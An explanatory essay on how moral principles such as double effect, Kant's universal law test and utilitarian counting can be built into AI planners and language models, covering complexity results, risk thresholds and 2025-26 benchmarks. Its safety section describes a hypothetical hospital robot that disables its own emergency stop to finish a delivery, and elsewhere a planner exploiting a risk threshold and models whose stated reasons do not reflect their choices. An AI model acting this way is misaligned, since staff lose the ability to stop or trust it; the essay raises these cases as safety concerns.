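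Fixing the number of people would guarantee an answer. If the only people are Karli, Jan and Lou, "everyone" means these three, and a program can check every possible world. But with 1,000 people, there are a million possible facts of the form "*x* makes *y* a false promise". In this restricted version, one consistent world is short evidence that a maxim is *permissible*, whereas under double effect the short evidence shows that an action is *impermissible*.

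| What the program checks | What it must rule out before it approves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | A negative label in the plan | In P |
| Double effect, five conditions | A set of deletions that shows a harm to be a means | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect with the least harmful route | A less harmful plan, however long | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian counting | A reachable state with a higher total | PSPACE-complete |
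| Universal law test in first-order logic | A proof of a contradiction, however long | No procedure always gives an answer |

A utilitarian who described outcomes in unrestricted first-order logic would also face the obstacle in the last row, while a Kantian who reasoned about only three people would avoid it. The row therefore doesn't show that Kant's principle is inherently harder than Bentham's.

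### Why other analyses give different rankings

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology fall into equivalent complexity classes and that only hedonism is less complex. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory and analysed how long it takes to meet it. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, consequentialism and deontology both needed exponential time in Reynolds's worst case, which they say conflicts with Lindner and colleagues' result that deontology takes linear time.

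Both results can be true because they concern different problems. Lindner and colleagues' version of deontology starts with a finished plan and a label for each action, so the program only has to read the labels. If it had to work out whether each action violated a duty, its running time would depend on how the programmer defined the duties. Deontology therefore has no definite complexity until the input is specified.

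Stenseke's own analysis shows that the same moral theory can pose an easy problem or an intractable one, depending on how many actions the agent can choose from and combine. It begins with an agent that can ask an infallible source for the value of any action's outcome. To choose the best of *n* single actions, the agent needs *n* questions. If it may combine up to two different actions, the number of questions grows with *n*². If it may combine any number of them, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and still more if their order matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 with order, and ten give 1,023, or 9,864,100 with order.

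These combinations differ from the states that Lindner and colleagues search. Their planner can repeat actions any number of times, which makes the very long plans possible, while Stenseke does not let an agent repeat an action.

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible applies to machines that must find the best answer to every problem, however large. A robot with four possible actions can check all the combinations. For larger problems, a program can sometimes guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the best one, but the guarantee may be weak. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. Whether an agent may settle for 50 is another moral question, and somebody has to answer it before the program can use the approximation.

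### Where do the numbers come from?

So far the values of outcomes have been part of the input. According to *Evaluative Cognition*, AI researchers who work on planning generally assume that an agent can attach values to states of affairs, and say little about where those values come from.

Adding up the values of separate facts keeps the list short. Thirty yes-or-no facts need only 60 numbers, one for each fact being true and one for it being false. But values do not always add up. If a town has two wells, losing one may be a nuisance worth −1, while losing both is a disaster worth −1,000, not the −2 that addition gives. The modeller can correct this by adding a separate fact, "the town has no water", but has to notice the problem first. If every combination of the 30 facts could be special, the modeller would need more than a billion numbers.

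The sum also covers only the facts in the final state. An operation without anaesthetic has the same total as one with it if the patient is healthy and free of pain at the end. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to carry earlier harms into the final state, for example by adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true.

Comparing different people's gains and losses also requires a way to combine them. In a 2016 paper on robots that move among people, Lindner asks whether a robot ought to intrude on one person's personal space to avoid intruding on several people's, and proposes four ways of combining the intrusions. The choice of method can change the robot's route. Suppose that the left-hand route causes one woman 5 units of discomfort and the right-hand route causes three other people 2 units each. The totals are 5 and 6, so a robot that minimises total discomfort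 goes left, while one that minimises the greatest discomfort to any one person goes right.

Even a programmer who has decided to use the sum must decide how large a unit of discomfort is for each person. If all of the woman's numbers were 1.5 times as large, she would still rank every option the same way, so her choices would not reveal the difference. But the discomfort for the left-hand route would now be 7.5, and the robot would go right. Observing what each person prefers is therefore not enough to determine how one person's discomfort compares with another's.

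Uncertain outcomes also require a choice of decision rule. Stenseke describes an action with a 20% chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80% chance of one worth 4. Its average value is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. If a second action is certain to produce an outcome worth 2, an agent that maximises the average value chooses the first action, while one that maximises the worst-case value chooses the second. Stenseke points out that the two rules take about equally long to compute but differ morally.

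The programmer also has to decide how far ahead the machine should look. Systems that learn from rewards often use a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a result *t* steps away by *γ*ᵗ. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 now and a harm of 100 after 50 steps. With *γ* = 0.9, the harm counts as only about 0.5, so the benefit outweighs it. If *γ* is 0.99 instead, the harm counts as about 60 and far outweighs the benefit. A small change in a seemingly technical setting therefore determines whether harm to people later counts for much.

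How far ahead an agent must plan also affects whether the problem can be solved. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, studied how hard it is to test and find small plans with uncertain results. Depending on the question, these problems are complete for classes ranging from NP and co-NP, where short evidence can confirm a "yes" or a "no" respectively, up to PSPACE. Stenseke reports that choosing the best course of action for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is PSPACE-complete if the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. If it has to consider an unlimited future, no procedure can solve the problem in every case, and the utilitarian is then no better off than a Kantian whose proof search never ends.

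### A separate answer for each sense of "harder"

Utilitarian counting is the easiest of these principles to *state*, once someone has decided what to add up and over what period. Double effect needs a definition of "means" that gives the same result however the modeller describes the facts, and Kantians still disagree about what kind of contradiction the categorical imperative tests for.

Utilitarian counting is not clearly the easiest principle to supply with facts. Double effect needs more inputs, but it can tolerate rougher numbers. If one rescue plan has a total of 10 and another 10.1, an error of 0.2 can reverse the utilitarian verdict, but both totals stay well above 0, which is all double effect requires of them. The universal law test needs predictions about people's behaviour instead of values for outcomes. Programmers can check these predictions against evidence more readily than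 a comparison of two people's discomfort, although nobody can observe the imagined society in which everyone acts on the same maxim.

Judging a finished plan by utilitarian counting is computationally harder than judging it by double effect as Lindner and colleagues define it, because the program must check that no other plan has a better outcome. The universal law test can be harder than either unless the population is small and fixed.

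## How can a planner be made to obey such principles?

Checking a plan against double effect takes less computation than utilitarian counting, but a robot also has to find a plan that passes. Its developer has to decide where in that process to apply the principle. The program can test finished plans, steer the search away from bad ones, inspect another system's plans, or rank plans that all break some rule.

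Many planners describe actions in a notation called STRIPS, after a planning program from 1971. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. When a robot opens a door, for example, the planner adds "the door is open" to the state and deletes "the door is closed". Lindner and colleagues use a richer language of the same kind.

### Judging each action or the whole plan

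If a principle judges actions by their labels, a developer can enforce it by forbidding every action that fails it on its own, because no later action can cancel a negative label. This method does not work for principles that judge effects, because it could forbid a necessary step that is harmful on its own, such as a surgeon's first cut. It can also miss delayed harm. Benninger (2018) points out in *Moral Planning* that pulling the lever in the trolley problem has no immediate bad consequence, because the trolley kills somebody only later.

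Judging the whole plan avoids both mistakes, but it leaves open how to treat harm that the agent later repairs. Lindner and colleagues define a *do-no-harm principle*, which forbids a plan if its final state contains a harm that the agent could have avoided by skipping some of the plan's actions. An agent may therefore hurt somebody and heal him afterwards, but it may not cure a patient's headache and then bring it back, because skipping the second action would have left her well. According to Lindner and colleagues, an earlier principle by Weld and Etzioni (1994) allows a harm in the final state if the harm was present at the start, though one of the principle's two versions forbids temporary harm.

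Temporary harm is a more serious problem for double effect, because the ban on harm as a means covers only harms that still exist in the final state. Suppose a robot can fetch a medicine only while a guard is out of the way. It locks the guard in a side room, takes the medicine and lets the guard out again. If locking has the label 0, this plan passes all five conditions, although the robot used the guard's confinement to reach its goal. The plan would fail if the robot left the guard locked in. A planner that searches for permissible plans could therefore make this one pass by adding the release.

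Recording the harm in the final state as a lasting fact, "the guard has been locked in", lowers the plan's total, but the plan still satisfies the ban on harm as a means. If the program deletes only the record, the guard is still locked in while the robot takes the medicine, so the record counts as a side effect. To fix this, the program would have to test the harms in every state the plan passes through.

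### Searching for a permissible plan

A planner can apply three of the five conditions before it starts. Two concern only the goal, so the program can check them once. A third rules out actions with a negative label, which the program can remove from the available actions. The other two, the ban on harm as a means and the requirement of a positive total, depend on the final state. A partial plan that fails them may still pass once it is complete, so the planner cannot safely discard it.

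Benninger built and timed several planners for the do-no-harm principle, which poses the same difficulty. They are based on A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. Benninger adds a penalty for harm:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *ω* · *m*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the cost of the actions so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. The planner compares the partial plan with shortened versions of it, and *m* is the largest number of existing harms that any one of these versions would have avoided. With a weight *ω* of 10, one avoidable harm counts as much as ten extra actions. The planner postpones such plans instead of pruning them, because a later action might undo the harm. It rejects only plans that reach the goal and still contain avoidable harm.

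Benninger tested the planners on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In this version, a cat dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track. The table gives search times in seconds for planners that used no estimate of the remaining distance. With the "rough penalty", the planner counts every harm in the current state, whether or not the player caused it, and runs the full check only once a plan is finished.

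| Puzzle | Actions in the plan: ordinary planner / do-no-harm | Ordinary planner | Full check at every step | Rough penalty | Check on finished plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.001 | 0.571 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 7 / 9 | 0.001 | 4.4 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 5 / 22 | 0.001 | over 3,600 | 0.168 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 5 / 22 | 0.001 | over 3,600 | 744 | 851 |

The ordinary planner crashed the train in the first puzzle and killed the cat in the others. Puzzle 4 is the same as puzzle 3 except for a train crash that nobody can prevent, yet it took about 4,000 times as long. In puzzle 3, the program can approve a plan at once if nothing bad is true at the end. In puzzle 4, the crash always happens, so the program has to confirm that the player could not have avoided it by skipping some actions. A plan with 22 actions allows 2²² = 4,194,304 ways of keeping or skipping them. A robot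 in a real town would face many harms that it cannot prevent, so its planner would need a faster way to discount them.

Checking only finished plans worked almost as well as the rough penalty. In puzzle 4 the planner examined 4,674 finished plans, but it rejected nearly all of them immediately because doing nothing would have avoided the harm. Only the plan it accepted needed the long check. Benninger notes that this shortcut is specific to the do-no-harm principle, and that guiding the search might be more worthwhile for other principles, such as the ban on using harm as a means. An ordinary estimate of the remaining distance did not help much, because it strongly favors the shorter route that runs over the cat.

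The wording of the actions can also cause the planner to miss a harm. In one of Benninger's examples, the player walks past a crate on the track and the train hits it. If the player had waited one turn first, the same moves would have pushed the crate to safety. But the software had stored the second move as "go right from square 2 to square 3", and a player who has waited is still on square 1. The program skips this move as impossible, so it may never detect that the crash was avoidable. Rewriting the action as "go right" solved the problem, but preparing the puzzle for the search then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07.

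### Adding a check to an existing system

A developer who already has a planner may prefer to leave it unchanged and check its output. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a separate layer for this, which works like a program that verifies other software. In a STRIPS planner, the layer takes the declared goal as the system's intention, and the developer only has to add a ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory. The layer can check one action at a time or try to prove that everything the system might do in a given situation complies with double effect. Proving this for all situations is beyond the logic they use. Including effects further in the future makes the check stricter.

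They sketch a similar layer for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world and whose actions have uncertain results. A robot that hears a noise behind a door might assign a 70% probability to somebody being there, update that probability as it hears more, and choose the actions with the highest expected reward. It follows a policy, which specifies an action for each set of probabilities, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

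Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain how such a system could represent goals and separate good effects from bad ones, but acknowledge that their version of double effect cannot handle uncertainty. A program could run the deletion test on each possible course of events and might find that a harm serves as a means in 3% of them, but somebody would still have to decide whether 3% is too much.

### When no plan passes

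A planner that finds no permissible plan may not have searched long enough. In Benninger's third puzzle, the planner that made a full check at every step ran for an hour without a result, while simpler versions found a harmless plan in under a second. A robot that must act by a deadline therefore needs a fallback even if a permissible plan exists.

Inaction is the obvious fallback, and the do-no-harm principle always permits it. The stricter principle based on Asimov's first law does not always permit it, and in both trolley cases it leaves the agent with no permissible option. Stopping partway through a task may also be dangerous. A care robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed can't just switch itself off, so its developer would need to prepare a safe way to end each task early.

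A planner can also choose the plan whose worst violation is least serious. According to Lindner and colleagues, Dennis and colleagues (2016) do this with rules that state how severe it is to violate each ethical principle. A drone with a failing engine might then land on a farmer's crops instead of a busy road. Lindner and colleagues point out that this method ranks plans by their consequences, regardless of whether a harm is a means. On the footbridge, the worst violation is a death whether or not the agent pushes the man, so the developer's rules settle the dilemma before the planner runs. The agent pushes him if the rules break the tie by counting deaths, and lets the five die if they treat using somebody's death as a separate and more serious violation.

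Handing the decision to a person avoids the need for a fixed order, but it works only if the person has time to answer and the planner can wait safely. A warehouse robot planning tomorrow's deliveries can ask its supervisor, while a robot at the trolley switch probably can't. The supervisor also has to understand why the planner rejected its own plans.

### Explaining a refusal

A program can more easily explain why a plan violates a principle when the principle has several conditions, because it can name the condition that failed and the fact responsible. To explain why a plan fails the utilitarian test, the program has to describe a better plan, which may be too long for anyone to follow.

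Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, let a person question a plan by suggesting an alternative. Their example is the care robot that lies to an elderly man, here called Frank, to make him exercise. The robot could also beg him. Their program answers the question "Why not beg?" as follows:

1. It adds a constraint to the planning problem that forces the robot to beg and excludes the lie.
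2. The original planner solves the changed problem.
3. The program checks that the new plan would also work in the original problem.
4. It tests both plans against an ethical principle chosen by the user, and compares the reasons for the two verdicts.

Under the principle that a plan may contain no bad action, the program reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging him is not bad. The user can then suggest another change, so a supervisor could use the program to look for an acceptable plan when the planner has not found one.

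The program looks for reasons that are both sufficient and necessary for a verdict. "Lying to Frank is bad" is sufficient because it rules out the plan by itself, and necessary because the plan would be permissible without it. Double effect gives two reasons against pushing the man off the footbridge. Each is sufficient, so neither is necessary, and the program should report both.

An explanation that lying is bad only repeats what the programmer typed in. The condition on means can produce a more useful explanation, such as that Frank would not have exercised without his false belief. A user who knows Frank can dispute that. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested whether their explanations help people understand plans. Their models assume that each action has one certain result, so begging always works as well as lying does. If Frank exercised only one time in five when the robot begged,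 the supervisor would be comparing an honest plan that will probably fail with a dishonest one that will probably succeed.

### How much risk makes an act forbidden?

Utilitarians usually deal with uncertain results by maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, drug A has an expected utility of about 8, while B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495. She should therefore prescribe A, although she knows one of the others would be better.

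An absolute prohibition such as "never kill a patient" has no numerical value that Jill could multiply by a probability. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways of applying such a prohibition to a risky act. One is to forbid the act if there is any chance that it violates the prohibition. Nearly every act carries some such chance, including prescribing drug A, so a planner that followed this rule would reject almost every plan. Another is to apply the prohibition only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so a robot with imperfect sensors could ignore the prohibition.

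The remaining option is to apply the prohibition only if the probability of a violation is above some threshold, and otherwise let the agent weigh the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006) objected to this rule in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The agent may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but must never shoot one who doesn't realise what he is doing. The agent cannot be sure which kind either skier is.

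Suppose the limit is 5% and each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible because 4% is below the limit, but shooting both is forbidden because the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. With ten such skiers, that probability is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 33.5%. The rule therefore permits each shot, whether or not the agent fires the others, but forbids firing them all.

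A planner has to resolve this contradiction. If it checks each action separately, it is allowed to shoot all ten skiers. If it checks the whole plan, it is allowed to shoot only one, and an operator could get around the limit by submitting ten separate plans. Expected utility avoids the conflict because the risks add up along with the benefits.

### Ways of keeping the prohibition

Huemer considers whether double effect could make zero tolerance workable. A pilot may be certain that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he does not know whether his bombs will kill any. According to Huemer, Smith and Jackson doubt that people can be so certain of their intentions. That doubt matters less for a planner whose declared goal anyone can read. Huemer also objects that a ban on intentionally harming the *innocent* still depends on who is innocent, and this objection does apply to planners.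 If a security robot locks a man in a room, its plan shows that his confinement is a means, but the robot may be unable to determine whether he is a burglar or a cleaner, so it also needs a limit on the probability that he is innocent.

A developer could instead limit the total risk of all the robot's actions. Huemer replies that a court system that convicted people only on overwhelming evidence would still exceed any sensible limit after millions of trials. If each jury had its own 5% limit, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. Similarly, if each delivery carries a 0.01% risk of a violation, a robot with a lifetime limit of 5% has to stop before its 513th delivery. A fleet of 1,000 robots sharing that limit would have to stop while some robots had yet to make a delivery.

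Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that moral constraints protect individual people, so an agent should not add together risks to different people. On this view, the agent may shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of being killed wrongly. A planner would need to track the risk to each person separately and refuse to impose a second 4% risk on the same person.

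Huemer objects that an agent could satisfy this rule by choosing its victims at random. He imagines a soldier with a limit of 10% and several ways to end a war. The rule forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, but it permits letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and killing its million inhabitants, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. Few soldiers would think of this, but a planner that searches for any plan below the limit could easily find it.

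Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. His argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose somebody wants to watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Watching is worth 20 and painting 5, while keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the chance that he promised is 50%, the options compare like this:

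| Chance of a value of at least ... | Painting | Watching the game |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| +∞ | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised is 49%, watching the game is more likely to reach 20 (51% against 49%), and painting no longer dominates. The 50% limit therefore follows from the comparison, so nobody has to choose it. It falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil the afternoon. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum standard, since a judge should not punish people who have a 49% chance of being innocent. A developer who wanted more protection would still have to pick a stricter limit.

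For the two skiers, Tarsney recommends judging each choice separately rather than the plan as a whole, and holds that a sequence of choices has no probability limit of its own. This makes the verdict depend on which actions are available. If the agent could shoot each skier separately, it is permitted to kill both with a single bullet, because doing so counts as two choices. If a single bullet for both is the only shot available, there is one choice with a combined risk above the limit, and the agent must let all twenty people die. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

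*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses the proposal to ignore small enough chances of violating a duty, which would let an agent prescribe drug A despite a tiny risk of death. A programmer could treat any risk below one in a million as zero. But a fleet that made ten million deliveries, each with a risk just below that limit, would probably cause several violations even though its planners had treated each risk as zero.

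Huemer proposes replacing the absolute prohibition with a large but finite weight *W* for each violation, so that a probability *p* of a violation counts as *p* × *W*. If *W* is 100, *p* is 0.04 and each shot saves ten people, each shot is worth 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6 and two are worth 12, so the agent may shoot one skier or both. This is easy to add to a planner that already maximises expected utility, but it permits killing somebody known to be innocent if that saves more than 100 people. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

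### Would an obedient planner be safe?

Even a planner that dealt with risk correctly could obey its moral rules and still be dangerous. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) accepts that deontology looks like an attractive source of rules for AI because it is popular, relatively easy to implement and committed to avoiding harm. But he argues that advanced systems governed by standard versions of it need not be especially safe. These include versions that give more weight to avoiding harm than to providing benefits, and versions that require consent. In his view, neither morality nor safety guarantees the other, and developers should prefer safety when the two conflict.

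A plan could meet the five conditions for double effect and still be unsafe. Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine finds that a motorised door has no power. It takes the battery out of its own emergency stop and uses it to open the door. The plan is permissible because taking a battery is labelled 0, nobody is hurt and the patient gets the medicine. But the staff can no longer stop the robot if something goes wrong.

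One commenter on an earlier draft of D'Alessandro's paper said that powerful AI systems may exploit the wording of rules in unpredictable ways. D'Alessandro agreed, and added that a deontological agent's behaviour depends on more than the wording of its rules. The comments also included a suggestion to base the rules on boundaries that an AI must not cross. D'Alessandro replied that this has much in common with libertarian deontology, which philosophers have discussed since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s, and pointed to the literature on non-interference and non-domination.

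A programmer could adopt part of that suggestion by counting the staff's loss of control as a harm in itself, but double effect would still permit the hospital robot's plan. If the loss is worth −1 and the medicine +5, the total is still positive. The loss is also only a side effect, because the door opens thanks to the battery, not the broken emergency stop. In a companion post, *Safe AI and moral AI*, D'Alessandro argues that avoiding large-scale harm should take precedence over moral alignment. A developer who agreed could keep the emergency stop out of the moral calculation and have the planner discard any partial plan as soon as it disables the stop, whatever good the rest of the plan would do.

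## Do language models apply these principles without formal rules?

A planner can obey a principle only after somebody has written down the goal, the values, the action labels and what causes what. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues, can be used without this work. A developer can state the principle in ordinary English and ask the model to apply it, or train the model on examples of answers that follow it. Either way, the developer leaves it to the model to identify what counts as a means or which maxim an act expresses. But the developer can no longer read the rule the system follows and has to infer it from the answers.

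The best evidence of whether a model applies double effect would come from pairs of cases that differ as little as possible except in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Suppose smoke is filling a mine in which five people are trapped. In one version, the agent can save them by reversing a fan, which drives the smoke into a side passage and suffocates a miner there. In the other, the exit opens when a sensor detects a death, and the agent can save the five by shutting one miner in the smoke. Each choice kills one person and saves five. A model that applies double effect should permit reversing the fan and forbid shutting the miner in.

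A researcher would have to count a pair of cases as correct only if the model gets both right, because a model that forbids all killing would judge half of the individual cases correctly without drawing the distinction. The switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem would make a poor test, because people have written about them so often that a model could repeat the usual verdicts from memory.

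The two versions of the fishing-hook story differ only in how many neighbours are interested, so they form a similar pair for universalisation. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 address these questions less directly.

### A paragraph of Kant in the prompt

*MOREBENCH* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas that grades how models reason rather than which option they choose. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma, and gave each a weight between −3 and +3. Another language model judges which criteria the reasoning meets.

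A separate set of 150 dilemmas covers five moral theories, with 30 for each. The model receives a one-paragraph definition of a theory and has to reason from it. The Kantian definition includes the universal law test and the formula of humanity.

The 14 models averaged 65.9% for Kantian reasoning, 64.8% for utilitarian reasoning and 58.0% for virtue ethics. Programmers find utilitarian counting much easier to write as formal rules than Kant's principle, but these models did about equally well with both in ordinary language.

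Of the four studies, only this one asked models to universalise, but it gives the whole Kantian paragraph a single score. That paragraph also lists duties to obey the law, develop one's talents and promote other people's happiness. A model could therefore earn many of its points without testing what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim.

On the main set, the models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logical process. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the latter, but the individual scores average 47.9%.) The logical criteria cover how the considerations interact and whether the conclusion follows from them. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give its pupils fewer hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the interests of pupils, parents and coaches, but did not point out that pupils who stop thinking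 for themselves will probably play worse in tournaments. The universal law test depends on inferences of this kind, such as that widespread lying would lead lenders to stop believing promises.

Gemini's low score of 26.9% for logical process may be partly due to incomplete evidence, since companies with closed models usually release only summaries of the models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a step. The highest score, 65.1%, went to Qwen3-235B, an open model whose full reasoning was available. All 14 models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, the scores showed almost no correlation with results on mathematics and programming benchmarks, so models that improve in those subjects won't necessarily improve on this benchmark.

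The criteria can also penalize a strict moral principle. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must either continue towards the summit for research or turn back because a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Claiming that one option is universally correct carries the maximum penalty of −3. This criterion belongs to the main set, which the experts tried to keep neutral between theories, but a Kantian who derived an absolute prohibition would lose points for stating it.

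### Reasons before and after the answer

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups have one to five people and vary in age, gender, fitness and social status.

Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or following the law. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share of the reasons from the consequentialist share. They also measured each model's tendency to save the larger group, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

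| Order | Consequentialist minus deontological share | Consequentialist share | Tendency to save the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then the choice | 0.052 | 52.6% | 0.792 |
| Choice first, then the reasons | 0.230 | 61.5% | 0.641 |

In reasoning before the choice, consequentialist reasons are on average slightly more common than deontological ones, although according to the paper's abstract this reasoning tends to favour deontological principles. Deontological reasons are in the majority only when the two groups differ in gender or social status. Reasoning before the choice is still less consequentialist than reasoning afterwards.

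More surprisingly, the last column shows that models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, even though they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. This may be partly because of how the reasons are classified. Treating all lives as equal counts as deontological, but utilitarians also treat all lives as equal, which is why they prefer to save five people rather than one. Samway and colleagues found that models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. The classification of a reason is therefore weak evidence of the principle behind the choice.

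The study measures only a general leaning. The people the car hits are not a means of saving the others, so under double effect every version is a choice between side effects. None of the 16 types of reason concerns using a person as a means, or what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The method also discards one possible deontological answer, which is to refuse to choose who should die. If a model refused, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times in total.

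More capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, and more deontological reasons when the groups were equal. This pattern is consistent with double effect, under which numbers also matter once it is clear that nobody is being used. But a model that didn't follow double effect could show the same pattern, because there is no difference in numbers to weigh when the groups are equal.

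The effect of order is harder to defend, because the dilemma is the same whether the model explains itself before or after choosing. Samway and colleagues also cite research by Sclar and colleagues, who found that replacing spaces with line breaks in a prompt could change a model's answers, even though nobody would include such details in a maxim.

The order of reasons and choice also matters when someone asks a model what it intends. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model which chooses first may rely on associations from its training and then construct a justification. In their data, reasons given before the choice predicted it better than reasons given afterwards. Even reasons given first do not prove intention, because other researchers have found that models do not always base their answers on their written reasoning. If a security robot locked somebody in a room and then explained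 that the confinement was only a side effect, its explanation would be weak evidence of what it had intended.

Training can also change whether a model leans towards consequentialism or deontology. Samway and colleagues tested six models trained to reason at length, along with similar models that lacked this training. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and the sixth gave slightly fewer. The researchers also examined four models before and after training on pairs of answers, which teaches a model to produce the answer people prefer. The three larger models became less consequentialist and the smallest became more so. A developer who finds that a model leans towards deontology would therefore have to check again after each round of training.

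### Rewarding a model for following one theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to make a language model lean toward a chosen moral theory. They used 680 dilemmas on which human judges had disagreed, each with two possible actions. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned about every dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical points of view, and An and Du recorded the action it chose under each theory as that theory's answer.

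An and Du then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. The model earned rewards for choosing the action the theory prescribes and for reasoning according to the theory. Finally, they tested it on dilemmas that were not in its training data, without specifying which theory to apply.

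To measure the result, they first calculated *s*, the share of a theory's recommended actions that the model chose. They then converted the shares for the three theories into scores that add up to 1:

*score*(*f*) = e^(*s*(*f*)/*τ*) / (e^(*s*(1)/*τ*) + e^(*s*(2)/*τ*) + e^(*s*(3)/*τ*))

Here *f* is the theory, and *τ* is a positive number that controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. On the new dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training, and the deontological score rose by 0.450 after deontological training, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular dilemmas.

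These gains do not mean that the model changed its choice in 75.7% or 45.0% of the dilemmas. With *τ* = 1, a theory's score can rise by at most about 0.42, even if the model goes from never choosing that theory's action to always choosing it. Both reported gains are larger, so *τ* must have been smaller than 1, and a smaller *τ* makes modest differences look large. With *τ* = 0.1, for example, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 70% of dilemmas and each of the other theories' actions in 50% would get a utilitarian score of 0.79.

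The position of the actions may also partly predict the deontological answers. In the test set, the deontological action came first in 74.7% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the utilitarian action. If the model saw the actions in that order, it could have matched the deontological answer 74.7% of the time by always choosing the first.

For double effect, the more basic problem is that An and Du define a moral theory as the set of actions it recommends. This definition is convenient for awarding rewards, but double effect also depends on intention, so one air raid can be permissible and an otherwise identical one impermissible. An and Du summarize deontological reasoning as asking what one's obligations are and what one should never do, a summary that includes neither means nor universal laws. The trained model also learned Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of what deontology requires, so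 any errors in that interpretation became part of the standard.

### A constitution with an article on double effect

The most detailed attempt to put double effect into a language model is *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). It uses Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. The study compares four constitutions of ten articles each. One is deontological, one is consequentialist, and one is based on Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth is for a subordinate agent that leaves the choice of goals to humans.

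Article V of the deontological constitution, on double effect, calls harm that is only foreseen "potentially permissible". It does not define what counts as a means or explain when foreseen harm is too great. Article VII, on using people merely as means, also protects each person's body, labour and agency from use without consent. The articles do not settle whether the explorers in Foot's cave intend the fat man's death, so the model has to decide that itself.

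The articles also don't settle whether the prohibitions are absolute. According to Article I, good results never justify violating a moral constraint, but Article X mentions exceptions in catastrophic circumstances for "moderate deontologists" without stating whether the model should be one. The universal law test has no article of its own, although the paper describes Kantian norms as rules that everyone could consistently adopt.

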